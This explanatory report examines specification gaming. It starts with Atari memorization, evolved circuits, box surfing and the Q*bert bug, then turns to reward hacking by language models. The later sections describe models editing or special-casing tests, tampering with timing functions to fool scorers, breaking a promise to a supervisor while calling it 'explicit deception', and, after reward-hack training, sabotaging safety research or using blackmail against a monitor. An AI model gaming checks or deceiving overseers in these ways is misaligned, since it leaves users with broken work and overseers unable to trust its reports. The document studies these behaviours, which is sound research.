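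### Walking without sensors

In some benchmarks, a program that ignores its surroundings gets decent but not excellent results. Raffin and colleagues, whose precomputed gait worked on a real four-legged robot, also tested the method on five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare learning algorithms. In this method, a search program adjusts about a dozen numbers that set the size and timing of the joints' movements, while the learning algorithms in the comparison adjust thousands.

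The table gives average scores. SAC and DDPG are learning algorithms that receive readings from the body's sensors. The third column gives the precomputed gait's score when the search ran three times as long.

| Body | Precomputed gait | With triple the search | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 | 265 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 | 1,240 |
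| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 | 563 |

The precomputed gait beat SAC only in Swimmer, but it beat or matched DDPG in every task except Half-Cheetah. A modest score in these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a program uses its sensors. A score of 10,000 in Half-Cheetah is better evidence because it far exceeds the gait's best score, but it isn't conclusive. The gait was still improving with more search, and simple waves are only one kind of open-loop policy.

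Raffin and colleagues also disturbed the simulations. The precomputed gait's scores fell when they gave the bodies about 50 small pushes per episode. When they made one sensor noisy or faulty, the gait's scores didn't fall, but SAC's dropped quickly. When they trained SAC with the noise present, it learned to ignore that sensor and coped much better. It had evidently been relying on a reading it didn't need, and this hadn't shown in its high scores.

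Noise meant to discourage memorization should therefore change what happens in the game, which is why sticky actions work. Blurring the Atari screen would hurt only the programs that use the image, and a memorized sequence of actions would score as well as before.

### Matching the test to the claim

Whether a benchmark is flawed depends on what people use it to claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, proposes that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out test material should differ from what its developers could see. If the agent only has to solve one fixed kind of problem, new examples of that kind are enough. If it has to keep doing a task as conditions change, the test needs examples from changed conditions. An agent for a whole field, such as using the web, must be tested on tasks its developers haven't seen,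 and an agent for everything must be tested on entire fields they haven't seen.

The paper found that only 5 of 17 agent benchmarks had suitable held-out material or plans to add it. WebArena, in which agents carry out 812 tasks on copies of real websites, had neither. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8 percent of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. STeP's developers had written instructions for particular tasks in the benchmark. For example, to find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. This method is less extreme than a memorized Atari run, but it too would stop working if the environment changed, in this case if the site changed its addresses.

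Applied to Atari, the rule gives a different test for each claim.

| Claim | What to hold out | Would memorization pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The program can reach this score in this game, from this start, without noise | Nothing | Yes, and fairly |
| It can play this game despite small slips of the joystick | New random slips in every test episode | Almost certainly not |
| It can play this game under altered conditions | Other kinds of disturbance, or other versions of the game | No |
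| Its method can learn new games | Games that nobody used to adjust the method | Yes, if the new games are deterministic |
| It can play new games without practice | Whole games | No |

The ALE's builders had tested the fourth claim by reserving 50 games for evaluation, as the rule recommends, but that didn't exclude the Brute, which could train on each game before being evaluated on it. A benchmark for general learning methods therefore needs variation within each game as well as new games.

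The ALE already has suitable material for the third claim. The Atari 2600 had switches for choosing a game's difficulty and its alternative versions, if it had any. The ALE has supported these settings since version 0.6.0, so a researcher could train a program on one version of Space Invaders and test it on another.

### What determinism is good for

A deterministic environment has the advantage that anyone can repeat a run exactly. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model runs a simulated online clothes shop for between 30 days and a year, while customers place orders, suppliers fail and prices change. Time passes only when the model acts, and repeating the same actions reproduces the shop's accounts byte for byte.

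This lets an auditor check any score, and it makes loopholes easier to study. By examining 756 early runs and searching the code, the developers found seven ways to earn undeserved points. For example, a model that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks for attendance because the scoring counted only the periods it had played. The developers closed each loophole and wrote an automatic test to check that it stayed closed. They also built a program that tries all the old tricks. It now averages 0.04, compared with 0.76 for a simple set of rules that uses none of them.

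In principle, someone could beat StoreBench as the Brute beat Atari, by searching for a good sequence of actions and replaying it. The developers' main defence is to keep the simulator, the test tasks and two extra seeds (the starting values for the random events) secret. They also checked whether a crude search could succeed. In one task with a pass mark of 0.72, the best score was 0.21 after 300 episodes of random search and 0.40 after 300 episodes of gradual improvement. This is only partly reassuring, because the Brute played thousands of episodes per game.

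Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't run the shop. They can recalculate a score from its published accounts, but its exact repeatability is much less useful to them than to the developers.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues also trained a model on five tasks and tested it on eleven others, where its average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373. Training and testing used the same three seeds, and all the tasks share a catalogue and a sales history, so some of the gain might reflect familiarity with this shop. But most of the gain came from shipping orders on time and dealing with returns, which a model can do without knowing what will happen next.

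A benchmark can vary its episodes and still be reproducible. The random repeats in sticky actions come from a number generator, so a researcher who records its seed and the program's actions can reproduce a noisy episode exactly. If researchers use a new seed for each test episode and publish it afterwards, auditors can repeat the episode, but the program can't memorize it in advance. Machado and colleagues count reproducibility among the advantages of sticky actions. They reject one alternative, letting the program and the game run at their own speeds, partly because results would differ between computers.

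Determinism also gave Atari researchers less reproducibility than one might expect. Learning programs make random choices, so two training runs can end differently even when the game is deterministic. In deterministic Asterix, DQN's average score was 3,501, with a standard deviation of 420 between trials. The Brute's standard deviation was 1,018.

### Scoring the first attempt

A benchmark can also discourage memorization by counting the moves a program makes while it searches. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *Memento 3* (2026) describes a program for playing these games and treats each level as deterministic, so a sequence of moves that solves a level once should solve it again.

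The score, however, depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game, compared with people who were also new to it. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the organizers don't release for general use. In the official competition, programs play undisclosed games with no network access, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The score falls with the square of the number of actions, according to the same paper, so a program that takes twice as many actions as a person gets about a quarter of the credit. If a person needed 40 actions and a search like the Brute's needed 10,000, the search would get about 0.002 percent, even if the sequence it finally found were perfect.

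To make sure that luck wouldn't be enough, the developers also ran random players for up to a million steps and required that these players solve no level after the introductory one.

Under these rules, a program can think without adding to its count. It can, for example, build its own model of a game and try out sequences there. *Memento 3* lists replay among the things that don't add to the count, presumably meaning replay inside such a model. One program in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) stored a plan of 42 actions for a public game called m0r0. Partway through, it compared its model with 20 frames from the real game to check that the plan still held, then finished all six levels. Stored plans are evidently acceptable if a program works them out efficiently.

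The public games are less secure, because developers can practise on them as often as they like. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 percent on those games with added software for memory and modelling, against 13.3 percent for the model alone. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the system memorized anything, but ruling that out would take a test on hidden games.

Even hidden games offer limited protection if they resemble the public ones too closely. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from two earlier benchmarks in the series, which used grids of numbers as puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers into colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave no key and didn't mention the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of similar material. It concluded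 that private tests should differ in kind from anything public, much as *AI Agents That Matter* recommends.

### Atari papers since sticky actions

Atari researchers have had sticky actions for years but haven't adopted them consistently. The program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* outscored the human baseline in all 57 games within 390 million frames, but that headline result comes from games without sticky actions. The results with sticky actions are in an appendix. The program's developers also tuned its settings on eight of the 57 games, although Machado and colleagues recommend keeping the games used for tuning separate from those used for evaluation.

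The likely reason is that the paper compares its scores with published ones for earlier programs, and switching to sticky actions would have meant running those programs again at great expense. The paper reports both versions, which is a reasonable compromise.

John Carmack's 2025 remark about deterministic results on Atari 100k and the popularity of the ALE's predictable version also suggest that some papers omit sticky actions. Neither provides a count of papers, so the exact share is unclear. The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to use the default sticky-action rate and report it clearly.

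### Why the two verdicts don't compete

Exploitable flaws are common in newer benchmarks too. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark and build an exploit. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software faults, nine lines of code made every test report a pass.

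BenchJack could read each benchmark's code beforehand, so these results show which exploits are possible, not how often agents use them. The exploits also differ from a memorized Atari run, which earns its points under the game's rules, but the repairs are still worth comparing. On four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10 percent. In others, the agent and the scoring software ran in the same place, and new exploits kept appearing after each repair. Wang and colleagues describe such faults as "design choices to be undone". The ALE's determinism was easier to deal with because its builders could add noise between the joystick and the game without changing anything else.

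A program may have gamed a benchmark even if the benchmark was at fault. *AI Agents That Matter* holds benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one sound test is much easier than inspecting every agent. It also accepts that STeP's design made sense for its developers, who wanted to automate a fixed set of known tasks, but it still calls STeP's score misleading for anyone choosing an agent for real websites.

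Specification gaming requires some fault. A program can satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome only if the two differ. When the objective is a benchmark score, that difference is a flaw in the benchmark for its intended use. If such a flaw meant that the program wasn't gaming the benchmark, no case would count as benchmark gaming.

A benchmark can be flawed without anyone gaming it. The programs that won nearly every SMAC battle received full observations and played as their developers intended. Ellis and colleagues built the blindfolded players to test the benchmark and didn't accuse anyone of exploiting it.

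A charge of gaming concerns one program, but a flaw in a benchmark casts doubt on every score obtained with it, including scores that programs earned by the intended skill. Nobody had accused DQN of gaming when Machado and colleagues retrained it with sticky actions. It kept at least 89 percent of its score in all five games, which was good evidence that it hadn't depended on memorization. Its original scores could not have provided that evidence.

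## How should other optimizers that exploit their environments be judged?

The Atari case suggests four questions to ask about any optimizer, that is, any process that searches for high-scoring solutions.

- Will the exploited feature be present where people use the solution? The original ALE repeated exactly, but few practical settings do.
- Do the accepted rules of the task allow it? No rule of the ALE forbade memorization.
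- Does the solution still achieve the wanted outcome? A memorized run gets a high score without the general competency that the ALE's builders wanted to measure.
- Would the designers, on seeing it, change the test or adopt the solution? The ALE's builders changed the test.

### A circuit that worked on its own chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the circuit's task, which was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or a capacitor. Thompson allowed neither, and the circuit could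 use only 100 cells, each of which responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the cells. A computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated

fitness = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|

where i is the output voltage added up over one burst. The constants k₁ and k₂ closed a loophole. A plain wire from input to output can't tell the tones apart, but with both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave such a wire a little fitness and the search got stuck there. Thompson adjusted the constants so that a plain wire scored zero.

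After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay. Logic cells are groups of transistors that chip designers intend to be fully on or fully off, but the evolved circuit also used their behaviour in between. When Thompson fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, he found that some affected the output even though no wire led from them to it.

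Such effects are not part of the chip's logical design and vary between chips of the same model, so the circuit depended on the particular chip on which it had evolved. A manufacturer couldn't safely copy it onto a thousand others, but it would suit someone who needed one tone detector and kept that chip. The circuit's feedback loops and its way of keeping time broke conventional design rules, but Thompson had deliberately set those rules aside.

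The circuit also differs from a memorized Atari run because it responded to its input. The tones came in random order, so a circuit that ignored them and followed a timetable would have failed. Only a change of hardware would have exposed the weakness of Thompson's circuit. Thompson changed the test to exclude the plain wire but accepted the final circuit as a success.

### An oscillator that was a radio

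Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave by itself, from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kHz, without the capacitors that usually set the timing. According to Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, early attempts rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. They failed because random transistor circuits hardly ever oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on. Layzell then rewarded any output at all, even noise:

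fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest of 20 frequency readings, taken over 2 milliseconds, rewards steadiness. If f is 60 Hz or less, only a counts.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were acting as radio receivers, using the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. Those signals happened to be steady enough for 2 milliseconds at a time to score well.

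The radio failed as an oscillator because it didn't produce a steady wave at 25 kHz and needed nearby PCs to produce any signal. No written rule required the signal to come from the circuit itself, but the 60 Hz limit is good evidence that the experimenters assumed this. They chose that limit so that 50 Hz hum from the British mains wouldn't be mistaken for oscillation. They had excluded one outside signal in advance and evidently hadn't thought of the others.

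Bird and Layzell found another use for the result because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They present the radio as only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way that resembles natural evolution.

Some of the real oscillators are harder to judge. They worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. If the experimenters reloaded a circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if they set the switches in the original order. Circuits from earlier experiments had used the oscilloscope as a connection to ground and stopped working without it. Replacing the transistors of a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. These circuits did what Layzell wanted on the equipment where they had evolved, but some also depended on other objects in the laboratory.

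### Surfing on a box

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' points were the reverse. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the playing area, far from the fort.

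The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This worked because an agent in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent can also grab an object, which binds the two together. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and move, taking the box with it. A person standing on a box can't glide across a room like this, because there is nothing outside the box to push against.

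Box surfing is hard to fault within the simulation. The same physics applied to both teams, the seekers found the hiders, and the hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building a fort, though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this. But the skill is worthless to someone who wants to train a robot to search a real building.

The designers had mixed reactions to box surfing. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six stages of strategy, so it is part of their main evidence that competition can produce new skills. Later in the paper, they list it among "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. Baker told Quanta Magazine, in *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, that the team hadn't expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

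The researchers were less accepting when the hiders ran away forever behind a wall, and they stopped it. This was probably because the seekers could not counter running away, so it ended the contest, whereas box surfing gave the hiders a new problem to solve.

### Fireballs that went out

In one scenario of the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. For *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model.

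In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the monsters in the model from firing, and it could make a fireball vanish by moving as the fireball formed, neither of which is possible in Doom itself. The model was unreliable in situations unlike those it had learned from, and a search for high scores will tend to find those situations. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine.

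A setting called the temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so the score of 2,086 reflects how bad the model was and required no clever exploit. Raising the temperature made the model's faults harder to exploit, much as sticky actions disrupt memorized Atari runs, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

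This is the easiest of the six cases to judge. The controller exploited a feature that didn't exist in the real game, it didn't survive there, and the researchers changed the training environment. The lack of a rule against extinguishing fireballs hardly matters, because a learned model is useful for training only to the extent that it resembles the real game.

### Leaving the battle to someone else

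Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster on early experiments with SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark on which programs that could not see the game later did well. He recalls that the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area in which the learning agents controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster describes as "pretty competent", took over and fought for them. The same AI also controlled the enemy.

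SMAC was supposed to test whether separate learning agents can coordinate, but the agents had removed themselves from the fight, like a chess player who lets a grandmaster finish the game. The win was real and should have satisfied anyone who only wanted to win the battle, but it didn't show whether the agents could coordinate.

The built-in AI's takeover depended on the connection between the research software and the game, so an ordinary StarCraft player presumably couldn't use it. The researchers changed what happened at the boundary to prevent the takeover.

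### A bug in the original game

A Q*bert player completes a level by changing the colour of every cube in the pyramid while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play the game with an evolution strategy, a simple method that uses only the final score of each game. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each one play, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

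One network finished the first level and then hopped around apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink and awarded close to a million points before time ran out. The network triggered this in only 8 of 30 test games, which began after different random delays. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, and eight games near a million would account for almost all of that average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

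The bug seems to be in the game, not the emulator. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), one player reports triggering it on a real Atari console by copying the network's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Another remembers hitting the same bug by accident years earlier but always dying before benefiting from it. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reports that no human player is believed to have discovered the trick. That is not quite right if the second player's memory is accurate, though nobody seems to have exploited the bug before.

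In a second trick from the experiments, the character jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is right beside it, and the enemy follows and dies. The character loses a life but earns enough points for a new one, so the network could repeat the trick endlessly without finishing the level. A player in the forum thread already knew a version of this trick.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues call both tricks interesting solutions. MIT Technology Review ran a less favorable headline, *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating*. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version of Q*bert, told the BBC that the bug "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way.

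### Where the answers conflict

| Case | Is the feature present in use? | Do the rules allow it? | Does it achieve the wanted outcome? | What did the designers do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Yes on its own chip, not reliably on others | Yes, Thompson had set aside the usual conventions | Yes | Adopted it |
| Evolved radio | Only near the right PCs | No explicit rule, but the 60 Hz limit suggests not | No | Rejected it as an oscillator, valued it as a sensor |
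| Box surfing | Yes in the simulation, no in a real room | Yes | Yes in the game | Reported it as a strategy but also called it unwanted |
| Vanishing fireballs in Doom | No | No rule either way | No | Made the model more random |
| StarCraft handover | Only in the research software | No explicit rule, but it defeats the point of the test | Winning, yes; coordinated learning agents, no | Changed the boundary |
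| Q*bert bug | Yes, apparently on the original console too | Yes, under the ordinary scoring | A high score, yes; skill at the game, no | Reported it as interesting |

The Q*bert bug does well on the first two columns. Anyone playing the Atari cartridge could use it, and TASVideos would presumably accept it as a glitch in the game itself. But a player who triggers it is no longer playing the game in the usual sense. If the score is supposed to show how well a program can avoid enemies and clear levels, a million points from blinking cubes would be misleading even if the bug had been in every copy of the game since the 1980s.

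So a solution isn't legitimate just because the feature it exploits is permanent and permitted. The intended outcome has to count for more, because it was the reason for setting the task. For someone who only wants the highest possible score on that cartridge, the bug is an excellent solution.

Thompson's circuit, by contrast, relied on physical accidents that no manufacturer would guarantee, yet it did exactly what its designer wanted. Depending on a machine's quirks isn't gaming if the solution only has to work on that machine and does. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms in stable environments, which can thrive on narrow specializations. But the soldering iron shows why the user, before accepting such a solution, has to find out which parts of the surroundings it depends on and whether they will stay the same.

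The designers' reaction is the least reliable guide to whether an exploit counts as specification gaming. The hide-and-seek team both welcomed box surfing and wanted to get rid of it, and a team may leave an exploit alone because fixing it would take too much work.

### When the purpose changes

Someone could object that these questions are about the result and its use, not the optimizer. The evolved radio fails if people want an oscillator and succeeds if they want to study new sensors, although the circuit and the search that produced it are the same. If specification gaming is something an optimizer does, it seems strange that people could undo it by wanting something different from the result.

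The same behavior can be specification gaming in one case and not in another, because specification gaming depends on what people intended. Similarly, a foot-long ruler that is half an inch short is useless for measuring shelves but good for drawing straight lines.

If the judgment depends on purpose, people can excuse a result by choosing a purpose to fit it afterwards. As with the ALE, the result should be judged by the original purpose, and people should state any later purpose as a new one. The 60 Hz limit shows that Layzell wanted a circuit that made its own signal, so the radio was a failed oscillator, even if it was later interesting as a sensor.

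The objection is right that we learn little about an optimizer by judging one of its results. This hardly affects who is to blame in these six cases, since the optimizers had only a score to work with, unlike a language-model agent that has read its user's instructions, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the same optimizer will do next. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight mistake in the specification, where a poorer one would produce something closer to what the designer intended.

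Longer training, like a better algorithm, can lead an optimizer to an exploit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested their Q*bert networks after about a fifth of the full training time. The three runs then averaged between 5,850 and 8,000 points, and the scores showed no sign of the bug. Someone who checked the networks at that stage and approved the method would have had no warning that one run would later find it.

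## Does it matter whether the optimizer knows what was intended?

Nothing in the Brute's tree of past episodes represents what the ALE's builders hoped to learn from a score, so the program could neither respect nor ignore their wishes. A language-model agent, however, starts from written instructions and can often explain what the person who wrote them wanted.

Whether the optimizer knows what was intended affects which words fit. "Cheating" normally implies that someone knew what was expected and did something else anyway. Taking a stranger's umbrella, for example, is theft only if you know it isn't yours, though the owner loses it either way. "Exploit" implies much less, since even bacteria can exploit a cut in the skin. The Brute exploited the ALE's determinism, but it cheated only in a loose sense. CBS could sensibly ask whether Michael Larson had cheated on *Press Your Luck*, because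 he knew what the producers expected.

### Judging a behaviour and judging an agent

We can judge a behaviour by comparing its result with the result people wanted. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming this way, without mentioning what the optimizer knew. Judging the agent also requires finding out why it acted as it did and what it would have done with different information.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a property of agents. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The researchers exclude the boat in CoastRunners, which had no awareness of being scored. The Brute is a slightly harder case because it stores estimates of future points, and the researchers admit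 that the boundary isn't sharp. But the Brute has no notion that anyone set up the points for a purpose, so it presumably isn't reward-seeking either.

An agent's actions often reveal little about its reasons. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses a collection of recorded runs in which agents had exploited their tasks. A language model acting as judge caught 62 percent of the exploits when it could read the agents' reasoning and 44 percent when it saw only their commands and the computer's output, with 5 percent of honest agents wrongly accused in both cases. The reasoning may have helped by revealing an intention, or only by explaining what an obscure command was for.

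A list of joystick moves is even less informative, since a program that watches the screen could have produced the same list. The Brute's published algorithm, though, fully explains why it chose each move. Nobody has a comparable explanation for a large language model's choices, so researchers have to experiment.

### Test answers written into the code

Automated tests check code by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with expected answers. Code can pass by returning stored copies of those answers instead of computing them. Writing such code is the closest thing language-model agents do to replaying a memorized Atari run.

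Stored answers and stored sequences of moves both depend on the test being the same every time. The answers are useless for new inputs, and the moves fail when sticky actions delay some of them. Keeping some inputs hidden therefore serves much the same purpose as the noise Machado and colleagues added.

A memorized run of Space Invaders still shoots down the aliens, whereas a function that only returns the three sorted lists in the test file is useless to someone who asked for one that sorts addresses. The Brute also had to discover its moves over thousands of episodes. A coding agent can often read the expected answers in a file, and it may be violating its instructions when it uses them.

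Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models prioritize passing tests over following instructions. They altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written description. In one example, a model has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Correct code fails that test, so a model that passes must have done something like making a special exception for 7.

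GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks that involved repairing real software, but only 2.9 percent of a set of shorter problems. Some models edited the tests, while on the software repairs OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that handled the tests as special cases.

On short problems with two contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. The same instruction cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The Brute can't receive instructions, so its behavior couldn't have been changed this way.

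However, the highest cheating rates aren't clear evidence that the models knowingly cheated. The loosest prompt told them to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but they couldn't do both. A model that favoured the tests may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. This explanation is weaker for a second prompt, which left out the demand to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under that prompt.

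### Admitting it afterwards

In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that several leading models had exploited the way it scored their work. Zhong and colleagues mention one example, in which a model tampered with the timing function to fool the scoring software. When METR asked the models about such behaviour, they answered that it wasn't what users wanted, so they could evidently state the intention they had failed to follow.

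METR also tried different wordings of a prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| What the prompt added | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
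| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the requests in the table came close to stopping the behaviour. The rise from 80 to 95 percent may be too small to suggest defiance. All the rates are multiples of 5, so they could come from as few as 20 attempts per wording, in which case the rise amounts to three attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation, that METR's cases are examples from particular tasks and don't show how common the behaviour is in general.

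A model's answer afterwards is also imperfect evidence of what guided it at the time, because being asked may alert it to a problem it hadn't recognized. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that has convinced itself an exploit is acceptable is in a somewhat different position from one that expects its user to object.

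### What permission changes

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned the exploits and then behaved badly in other situations, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the models still learned to exploit them, but the bad behaviour didn't spread. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

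Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass, for example, by returning the expected answers. They ran the training five times for each version of the prompt. The permissive version included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

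The researchers then tested whether the models would deceive users, use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that had learned to exploit the tests without permission scored worse than before. Those trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned the exploits.

Training rewarded the same exploits in both cases, but the resulting models behaved differently elsewhere. Jose and Stastny suggest that models already associate reward hacking with bad conduct from the text they first trained on. Rewarding the exploit then strengthens that association, unless the prompt presents the exploit as something the developers want. Nobody understands the mechanism well, but it seems to depend on what the model associates with the behaviour. The Brute has no such associations, and its tree would be identical whether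 or not the ALE's builders approved of the exploit.

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to exploit the tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the permissive prompt. A model's stated opinion of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from using it, which is another reason to be cautious about the answers METR received.

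The benefit of permission isn't fully settled either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found the most misalignment on average with a prompt that asked the model to hack, though they say low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that models trained with permission looked safe in standard tests but could misbehave when given a prompt that resembled the permissive one, even one with the opposite meaning. Their models learned from written examples rather than by trial and error. The problem was smaller when the model had produced the examples itself or when the examples included reasoning, and both conditions are closer to Anthropic's method.

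### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs of two copies of the same model by training them on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If each copy then tends to write in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model gives the grader's preferences more weight than the users'.

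The researchers did this with four versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, using three such style choices and 14 kinds of programming task. The model's preference for the grader grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed comparatively little.

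They then replaced the style choice with a choice about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
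| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. This is better evidence about knowledge than an answer given after the fact, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed with it. In one example, the late version writes in its reasoning that leadership objects to broken commitments, calls its own plan "explicit deception", and carries it out.

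The evidence comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on tasks where they learned to tamper with their tests. On short tasks with one of the style choices, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86 after that training. Kimi K2.5's shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Two models can learn the same exploit and still differ greatly in how strongly the grader's preferences affect their behavior. The researchers point out that a model could even learn one narrow trick without any general tendency to follow its grader's preferences.

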